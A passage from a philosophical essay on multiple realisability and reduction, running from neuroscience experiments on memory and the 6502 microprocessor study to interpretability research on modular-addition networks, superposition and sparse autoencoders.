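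It also matters which effect we want to explain. List and Menzies give a condition for this in terms of probability. Let I be the intention, N the particular firing pattern that realises it, and E the effect. I screens off N from E if

Pr(E | I and N) = Pr(E | I)

In other words, once we know the intention, learning the exact pattern does not improve our prediction of E. This may be true when E is a reach to the left. It may be false when E is a reach that starts within a fifth of a second, because the monkey may react faster when certain neurons fire more strongly. The details of a neural state can therefore be irrelevant to one effect, like the atoms of Putnam's peg, but help explain another, like Sober's ingredients of cigarette smoke.

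### Explaining memory with molecules

Bickle's claim is stronger than Kim's. In *Philosophy and Neuroscience* (2003), he argued that neuroscientists already explain some behaviour directly in terms of molecules, without first deriving the image of a psychological theory that his earlier new-wave account required. They change a particular molecule in an animal, see how its behaviour changes, and trace the steps in between.

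An experiment on memory consolidation, the process that turns short-term memories into lasting ones, illustrates what he has in mind. When neurons are repeatedly active together, the connections between them can grow stronger. This strengthening has an early phase and a late phase, and the late phase requires the cells to make new proteins. The enzyme protein kinase A (PKA) helps switch on the genes for these proteins. In 1997, Ted Abel and colleagues bred mice with an extra gene that partly blocked PKA in the hippocampus and other parts of the forebrain. In slices of hippocampus from these mice, the early phase was normal but the late phase was much weaker.

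The researchers then put mice in an unfamiliar chamber and gave them a mild electric shock. Normal mice that return to such a chamber tend to freeze, a sign of fear. The altered mice froze as much as normal ones an hour after the shock, but much less a day later. They had evidently felt the shock and learned where it happened, but the memory had not lasted. Drugs that stop cells from making proteins have a similar effect on normal mice. The causal chain therefore leads from an enzyme, through genes and proteins, to the strength of connections and then to the animal's behavior.

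Bickle concludes that once neuroscientists have an account like this, psychological explanations of consolidation are useful only for suggesting what to investigate and for describing the results. He returned to the subject in "There's a New Kid in Town", a chapter in Dedrick and Trick's *Computation, Cognition, and Pylyshyn*. The chapter's subtitle names both computational cognitive science, which is Pylyshyn's field, and the newer field of "molecular and cellular cognition".

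Bickle is right that the experiment explains why the memory fades, and a psychologist who knew only that consolidation had failed would know much less. But by Woodward's standard, PKA corresponds to how long memories last, not to what they are about. If someone blocked PKA in the man who saw the crash, he might have forgotten the accident by the next day, but we would still need to know what he believed at the time to explain why he called an ambulance rather than a taxi.

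Neuroscientists have since changed what a mouse remembers. In 2013, Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues took hippocampal cells that had been active while a mouse explored one chamber and made them sensitive to light. They then activated those cells with light while the mouse received shocks in a second chamber. When they returned the mouse to the first chamber, it froze, although it had never been shocked there. This is much closer to what Bickle needs, because the experimenters altered content by acting on cells. But they chose the cells by what the mouse was experiencing when the cells fired. A physiologist who had only a list of the cells and their properties would not have known that activating them during the shocks would make the mouse afraid of the first chamber.

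### Sketches of mechanisms

Many philosophers of neuroscience reject Bickle's preference for molecular explanations but still think that psychological explanations depend on neural ones. They hold that scientists explain what a system can do by describing a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activities produce the behaviour. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes complete descriptions of mechanisms from sketches, which leave gaps or fill them with words like "process" and "control". He also distinguishes a how-possibly model, a guess about what might produce the behaviour, from a how-actually model, which describes the real parts. In 2011, Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that the functional explanations psychologists give are sketches of mechanisms. They considered these explanations worth having, but complete only when someone finds the parts of the brain that produce the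 behaviour.

Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, disagrees. One of his examples comes from Robert Cummins. If you stare at a bright lamp and then look at a wall, you see an afterimage on the wall, and it seems to shrink as you walk towards it. Cummins explains this by simpler abilities. You can register the size of the image on your retina, you can judge how far away the wall is, and you can combine the two to estimate the size of what you see:

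apparent size ≈ visual angle × distance

The afterimage always covers the same area of the retina. If it spans two degrees, it looks about 14 centimetres wide on a wall four metres away and about 7 centimetres wide at two metres. The explanation does not identify which parts of the brain are involved, and the abilities belong to the whole person.

A mechanist will object that a psychological explanation only redescribes what happens, or guesses at how it might happen. Weiskopf replies that psychologists can test whether people really have the abilities the explanation cites. If we explain a child's ability to do long division by her ability to copy, multiply and subtract, we need separate evidence that she can do each. With enough evidence, a guess becomes a well-supported account, even if nobody has examined her brain. He also thinks the word "sketch" covers two different faults. A model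 that leaves out irrelevant detail may be accurate, whereas one that includes parts the system lacks is wrong. In his view, a good psychological model can even contain components that do not match any single part of the brain.

The crux is how much behaviour alone can tell us about what happens between input and output. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that turns any number n into

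(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

It returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 unchanged but turns 6 into 126. A computer that added 2n − n at the end, instead of n, would take different steps but always give the same answers. Pylyshyn thought psychologists could distinguish such procedures mainly by measuring which problems take longer.

Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment shows how this works. He showed people a list of one to six digits and, two seconds after it disappeared, asked whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that they checked the digits one at a time. But the digit's position in the list didn't affect how long they took, so they apparently went through the entire list even after finding it. Sternberg obtained this surprising result about memory search by measuring response times, without recording any neural activity.

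Buller argues that response times cannot show which procedure a person uses unless steps of the same computational type correspond to brain states of the same type. One might think so because, if the brain could carry out the same step in a completely different way each time, we would have no reason to expect the step to take the same time. Buller concludes that Pylyshyn cannot both rely on response times and deny that computational types match neural ones.

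Buller's conclusion is too strong, because different mechanisms can produce the same timing, as the simulated lobster circuits did. Sternberg's inference requires only that the steps take similar amounts of time. But Buller is right that response times are weak evidence by themselves. The psychologist James Townsend later showed that people who checked all the digits at once, but more slowly when there were more of them, could produce the same response times as people who checked them one by one. Brain recordings might distinguish these possibilities. So Weiskopf can be right that a psychological model may be a complete explanation if it is true, even though mechanists are right that we often need neuroscience to find out whether it is true.

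### A microprocessor with known parts

Mechanists assume that neuroscientists can find the mechanism if they have enough data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this assumption on a system whose workings were already known. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that an Atari games console used in a nearly identical version. Engineers had worked out from microscope photographs how the chip's 3,510 switching transistors were connected, so the simulation could reproduce the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours, the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They ran each game for ten seconds, without anyone playing it, and analysed the results with standard neuroscience methods.

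Electrical engineering students learn how to explain such a chip well. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two stores called registers. The circuit that adds them is made of smaller circuits called logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead them towards this explanation.

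In one experiment, they disabled the chip's transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Neuroscientists learn from damage to parts of the brain in a similar way.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

Some of the 186 transistors belong to circuits that do simple things, like adding, that only *Donkey Kong* needed as it started up. A researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that these transistors were specialised for the game. Disabling any one of them stops the game, so each is a cause of the game's appearance by Woodward's definition. But the experiment hardly explains how the chip produces the game.

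The other methods had mixed results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to particular sights, but none of the five transistors Jonas and Kording show had anything directly to do with brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its calculations, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. So the methods picked up real features of the chip but didn't show how they fit together.

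This was not an entirely fair test of neuroscience. Jonas and Kording are more cautious about their study than *The Economist*, which reported it under a cover line that called the field's toolkit "faulty", according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017). They describe their use of the methods as naïve and warn against generalising from processors to brains. Brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip, and neurons come in many types and have far more inputs than transistors. They also admit that games are a poor choice of behaviour, because each one involves many computations at once. They would have learned more by disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as adding two numbers. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, though tasks that need only one are hard to find.

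Even a method that worked on the chip might fail on a brain. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that we know the chip's modules but not the brain's, or even whether the brain has a neat hierarchy of them.

The study gives some support to both sides of the dispute over mechanisms. Registers and adders occupy known areas of the silicon, and engineers can fill in every detail down to the transistors, so the functional account of the chip is what Craver and Piccinini mean by a sketch of a mechanism. But Jonas and Kording had all the detail and still lacked the functional account. They remark that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have looked for them. Even the complete account of the chip does not describe the events in *Donkey Kong*. The same chip runs all three games, and the program in its memory distinguishes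 *Donkey Kong* from the others, just as the language of the message determined the pattern of spikes from Pylyshyn's Morse-code box.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can make the same mistake as someone who reports a *Donkey Kong* transistor. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that many of them confuse finding the components that affect a behaviour with explaining, step by step, how the network produces it.

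## Different weights for the same computation

Nobody can list all the neural states in which a person believes there has been an accident, so it is uncertain how much those states vary. But for an artificial neural network, a few lines of algebra prove that many different sets of weights compute the same function. The dispute is over whether networks with these different weights share some other internal property.

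### Reordering and rescaling

In a network with one layer of n hidden units (those between the inputs and the output), each unit computes an activation aᵢ, and the output is v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ, where the v's are the outgoing weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only the order in which the network adds these terms. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so unless some units are duplicates, at least n! settings of the weights give identical outputs for every input. For 512 units, n! has 1,167 digits.

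Many networks use the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which is known as ReLU. Let z be the weighted sum that goes into a ReLU unit, including the constant. If we double the incoming weights and the constant, the unit's activation doubles. If we also halve its outgoing weight v, the rest of the network receives exactly what it did before:

(v/2) × ReLU(2z) = v × ReLU(z)

Any positive number will do in place of 2, so there are infinitely many equivalent settings.

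This proves multiple realisability in the literal sense, but it poses little threat to reductionism. By Shapiro's test, the order of the units matters no more than the colour of a corkscrew. Rescaling is more like the lobster circuits, in which one change makes up for another. But a researcher can remove both kinds of difference by convention, scaling every unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1 and then listing the units in a fixed order. Networks that differ only in these two ways will then have the same list of numbers, and having that list is a property that could appear in a bridge law.

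### Two ways to detect exactly one input

Some networks differ in ways that no such convention removes. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each of which is 1 (on) or 0 (off), and it should output 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks that do this:

- Network A: h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂
- Network B: h₁ = ReLU(x − y), h₂ = ReLU(y − x), output = h₁ + h₂

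| x | y | A: h₁ | A: h₂ | A: output | B: h₁ | B: h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are. Network B computes the distance between the inputs, |x − y|. If x and y are both 2, network A outputs 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, while network B outputs 0. The task does not cover inputs of 2, so neither answer is wrong. But reordering and rescaling preserve a network's output for every input, so the different outputs prove that no such change could turn network A into network B.

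Two networks can therefore be the same in three senses. They compute the same function if they give the same outputs for all the relevant inputs, as A and B do for the four rows of the table. They use the same algorithm if they also reach those outputs by the same steps. A and B use different steps, which one could confirm by changing a hidden unit's value while each network runs. Finally, two networks may have the same weights.

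He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers who interpret networks say which of Marr's levels a claim is about. A claim about the function might be that a model completes sentences grammatically. A claim about the algorithm might be that it finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim about the implementation might be that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is plural.

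Networks A and B do share a property at the level of weights. Any network of this shape that does the task must satisfy four equations, one for each row of the table, which contain only weights and constants. But these equations only restate the table in terms of weights. Someone who knew that a network satisfied them would know that it does the task, but not how. A more useful shared property would have to describe something that happens inside the network.

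### What two networks know about dogs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that networks with the same stored knowledge may have no such property. They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 statements about animals. Its output had to be above 0.9 for a true statement, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for a false one, such as "Fish have legs". After training, the network also correctly judged two new statements, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

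They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but their weights differ in many places. Neither network has a group of weights that stores only this fact, because every weight contributes to many answers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that indefinitely many networks could store the same fact, and that these networks have "no projectable features in common" describable in terms of units and weights.

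Ramsey and colleagues credit this formulation to Fodor, but they do not share his view that psychology is safe. Everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each of which may or may not play a part on a given occasion. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and the train is not running, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on what he knew about the hotel, the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make sense of that assumption in networks like these. They conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They do not claim that human memory does work this way, and they expect that Fodor and Pylyshyn might use the argument against connectionism instead.

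The argument applies only if the networks are rivals to psychological theories, as Ramsey and colleagues stipulate. If a network is one of many ways to implement a set of beliefs, differences in weights are no more evidence against beliefs than differences between brains are. Frances Egan makes another reply in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*: connectionism might fail to vindicate everyday psychology without showing it to be false, just as quantum physics does not vindicate our everyday belief in tables and chairs but does not show that there are none. Failing to vindicate beliefs is therefore not enough to eliminate them, but this does not answer the more specific charge that nothing in the network acts as a belief is supposed to act.

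Other critics proposed that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When the first network receives the code for "Dogs have fur", for example, its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas a pattern lasts only as long as the input. A disposition to produce the pattern would last, but they argue that the dispositions for different statements all depend on the same weights, so one cannot be active while another is inactive.

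Their case that the networks have nothing in common is weaker. Four hidden units can be put in 24 different orders without changing what a network computes, so some of the differences between the two sets of weights may only reflect the order of the units. The networks might also share a property that can't be seen in a list of weights. Ramsey and colleagues accept that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden code that stored each statement separately, but they think critics have to show that such a code is likely.

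### Addition on a circle

Researchers have looked hardest for hidden structure in networks that do modular addition, which works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Its attention step combines information from different positions in the input, here a and b, and an ordinary layer of units then processes the result.

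The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right. The researchers then examined its weights and activations and concluded that it was adding angles:

1. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn.
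2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

With only one value of k, the two answers next to the correct one on the circle would score about 0.998, which is hard to tell from the correct answer's score of 1. A different k arranges the numbers in a different order, with those two answers further from the correct one, so adding the scores across values of k widens the gap.

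This account fits the network closely. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the actual scores with this sum, the error on test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies (the values of k) reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

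The waves appear only if one lists the inputs in numerical order. Someone who had every weight but didn't know which number each input stood for would find the waves much harder to see.

### A second method in similar networks

To add angles, a network has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and attention makes this possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 with constant attention, so that the networks could only add the two points together. These networks learned a different method. The paper calls this method the Pizza and the addition of angles the Clock.

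A clock face shows how the Pizza works. The pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 each add up to 1 modulo 12, and the midpoints between the numbers in each pair all lie on one line through the centre. Every sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. This method requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU units compute them easily, as they do in network B.

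The Pizza has a characteristic weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The formulas for the scores reflect this:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In a Pizza network, then, the score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (the score depends entirely on the difference between a and b) to 1 (it does not depend on the difference at all). The value was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they restricted the constant-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75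 per cent. The network answered correctly 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

The researchers also trained networks with different mixtures of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and some seemed to use both. Many used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34 per cent arranged the numbers in circles by the researchers' strict measure. In others the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain.

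### How many ways there are to add

Zhong and colleagues seem to have found one function with several quite different realisations, as Fodor would expect. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm.

McCracken and colleagues start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets. In a network that adds modulo 66, a unit whose activity follows a wave of frequency 11 responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, so it detects a remainder on division by 6. Modulo 67, the same wave repeats slightly less often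 than every 6 numbers. The unit responds a little less to 6 than to 0, and less again to 12, so it detects the remainder only approximately. In their account, networks combine several approximate remainders, and the correct answer is the number that fits them all.

This abstract description has testable consequences. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that the number it learns does too. Networks that added modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact remainders. In networks with one to four layers, the researchers could replace the first-layer units with pure waves without reducing accuracy, though later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

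Later that year, an overlapping team made the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped the first-layer units by frequency and looked at the shape that all the input pairs form in each group's activity. In a supposed Clock network and a supposed Pizza network, both published by Zhong and colleagues, they found the same flat disc, which is the shape expected from the Pizza. The two kinds of network must still differ in some other way, because their scores depend on the difference between a and b to very different degrees.

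The same team also found a second shape. If a network receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding or averaging them first, the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs flattens it into the disc. Whether the torus and the disc are two representations or two views of one again depends on how much detail we include.

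| What the description specifies | Ways of doing modular addition |
|---|---|
| The answers | One |
| Combining approximate remainders | One, in the networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The shape of first-layer activity | A disc or a torus, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The steps from inputs to answer | Clock, Pizza, mixtures of the two, and others, according to Zhong and colleagues |
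| Which five of the 56 possible frequencies (modulo 113) | Up to 3,819,816 |
| The weights | Infinitely many |

Bechtel and Mundale complained that philosophers find multiple realisation by describing brains in more detail than minds, and the table supports their complaint. That doesn't make the choice of detail arbitrary, because different descriptions predict different things. Someone who knows that a network combines approximate remainders can predict roughly how many frequencies it will use for a larger modulus, without knowing whether it is a Clock or a Pizza. Predicting which pairs it is most likely to get wrong requires knowing whether its scores follow the Pizza formula.

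The number of algorithms that networks appear to use can also depend on the mathematics researchers use to look for them. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that networks multiply by a different and less intelligible method than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this mixture came from analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition.

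Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. If we list the numbers in this order, we can multiply them by adding their positions, counting from 0. When the researchers ordered the numbers in the corresponding way to analyse a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, they found a few clear frequencies, as in the networks that add.

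This is a warning for anyone who inspects two sets of weights and reports that they have nothing in common, as Ramsey and colleagues did. But their critics need the networks to share a structure that also records each fact separately, and the structure shared by the addition networks does not. The same few circles produce all 12,769 sums, so we still cannot ask whether the network used its knowledge that 3 + 4 = 7 on a particular occasion.

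### Whether separately trained networks converge

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often assume universality, meaning that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and mechanisms. If this is true, networks may share internal properties in how their activations are arranged, even if their weights differ.

Modular addition provides some of the best evidence that different networks converge on similar representations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies by many groups. A circle needs only two dimensions, whereas a general theory of classifiers predicts that networks sorting inputs into P classes end up with a representation in P − 1 dimensions, or 112 for addition modulo 113. The circle reflects the structure of the task, in which counting up eventually returns to the start. Block expected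 this kind of convergence, arguing that natural limits and learning push different mechanisms towards similar results.

The regularity has exceptions. Most of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their strict test for circles, although they had deliberately varied the networks' attention and size, which may explain some of the variety. A network's design also affects how many frequencies it learns. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of the inputs learn about n/2 frequencies when they add modulo n. Adding another layer or a trainable encoding reduces this to a few, and the researchers do not know why.

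Claims of universality have also failed on related tasks. Researchers who had studied modular addition proposed that networks use one general method for a family of mathematical operations, including combining two reorderings of a list. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained under the same conditions to combine reorderings and found a different method. McCracken and colleagues believe their account covers both modular addition and combining reorderings, but they acknowledge they have not tested the many operations in between.

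All these tests require someone to work out an algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to find out whether two networks share an algorithm without knowing what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task. They then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The pair scores 0 if they always are, and 1 if the two networks cannot be told apart this way.

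Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and they made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. Using the same algorithm therefore seems to be a matter of degree, as Block said of being a kind.

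They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Models from the same family agreed closely, with average scores of 0.73 for one family and 0.92 for the other, even though the largest had more than 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average across families was 0.13. This matches earlier studies, which found that the two families use different mechanisms for this task.

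The result counts against a strong form of universality, since both families complete the sentences but apparently in different ways. The high scores within each family are also weaker evidence of convergence than they appear, because models in a family have similar designs and training data. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why. They also used the earlier studies to identify which parts of each language model they could safely alter, so any mistakes in those studies would affect their scores.

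## Neurons, features and components of the weights as units of explanation

Sun and Toneva compared networks without saying what the networks' parts are, but a bridge law has to name kinds at both the higher and lower levels. The lower-level kinds in Fodor's schema might be single neurons, directions in activation space, or parts of the weights, all of which researchers have tried as units of explanation.

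### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons are the obvious place to start, because a network's design already separates them and some have a clear role. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves, and another in the same network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call such neurons polysemantic and say they arise because the network has more features to encode than it has neurons.

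A network can also spread one feature over many neurons, as in the networks Smolensky described. A neuron can therefore be in the same state when the network represents different contents, and in different states when it represents the same content. This is cross-classification in Pylyshyn's sense.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that the variables we want for explanations are generally neither neurons nor parameters. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They also call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism", since we know every part and still do not understand the whole. But physicists who posited particles were carrying out a reduction, because they used the particles to explain how larger things behave. Features could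 support a reduction equally well if researchers could identify them from properties of the activations alone.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the name for storing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that its activation is a point in a plane, and the network has to represent three features, each either present or absent. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

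- v₁ = (1, 0)
- v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1. For two different directions it is −0.5, for example v₂ · v₃ = 1/4 − 3/4. This nonzero reading is called interference, because an absent feature should give a reading of 0. If only one feature is present, a ReLU removes the interference, because the unwanted readings are all negative.

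| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features occur together, both readings are half what they should be, and when all three occur, the readings are the same as when none does. The arrangement therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. This condition is plausible for language models, because most of what they could represent is absent from any given sentence. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that small trained networks used superposition when features were rare enough. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they have room for a great many directions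 at nearly right angles, which makes the interference much smaller.

Someone who recorded only the first neuron would find the same value, −0.5, for features 2 and 3, and three different values, 1, 0.5 and 0, when feature 1 was present. But the directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ are also properties of the activations, and a single feature matches its direction exactly. So whether contents cut across the lower level can depend on the vocabulary we choose for that level, as Patricia Churchland suggested about the brain.

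### Extracting features from activations

In a trained network, researchers do not know these directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that they train to find them. Let x be a list of n activations from one layer. The encoder turns it into a longer list f of m numbers, called latents, none of which is negative and most of which are zero. The decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

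- f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function like ReLU. Each latent has its own direction, given by a column of W_dec, and its value determines how much of that direction to add. The set of directions is called a dictionary. In training, the computer adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and S is a penalty that rises as more latents are active. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can rebuild x well by using all its latents, but we learn little from the result. If λ is very large, nearly all the latents stay at zero and the reconstruction is poor. Another design, TopK, limits how many latents are active by keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero.

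The training objective contains no labels, so the computer sorts the network's states into latents before researchers label each latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. In the experiments on monkeys' reaches and mice's memories, by contrast, the experimenters sorted neural states by contents they already knew. If the procedure always produced the same latents, reductionists would have lower-level kinds that they could define without mentioning content but that still matched contents.

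### Larger dictionaries and other random seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its members do not divide further. Earlier work had already given reason to doubt that sparse autoencoders find such units. A small dictionary might have one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting.

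To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and measured the effect on the copying error. They compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for those at right angles. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce the error, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Latents that closely resembled an existing one tended to increase the error, because the combined autoencoder included the same information twice.

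The sparsity penalty also favours autoencoders that combine features. An autoencoder can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser even if the network processes colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke down a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

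The Einstein latent could still be the right unit despite this. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, but it is still a kind in chemistry because it behaves in ways that neither of them does. Similarly, the Einstein direction might have an effect on later layers that its parts do not have, such as making the word "relativity" likely. Testing this requires examining how the network uses the direction, which the geometry of the dictionary does not show. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, much as Block thought that the right kinds depend on what one wants to predict.

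The evidence for uniqueness is weaker. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Because the order of the latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both comparisons.

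For autoencoders with about 33,000 latents trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, 42 per cent of the latents were shared. In a comparison of nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30 per cent were shared. The unshared latents were not all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

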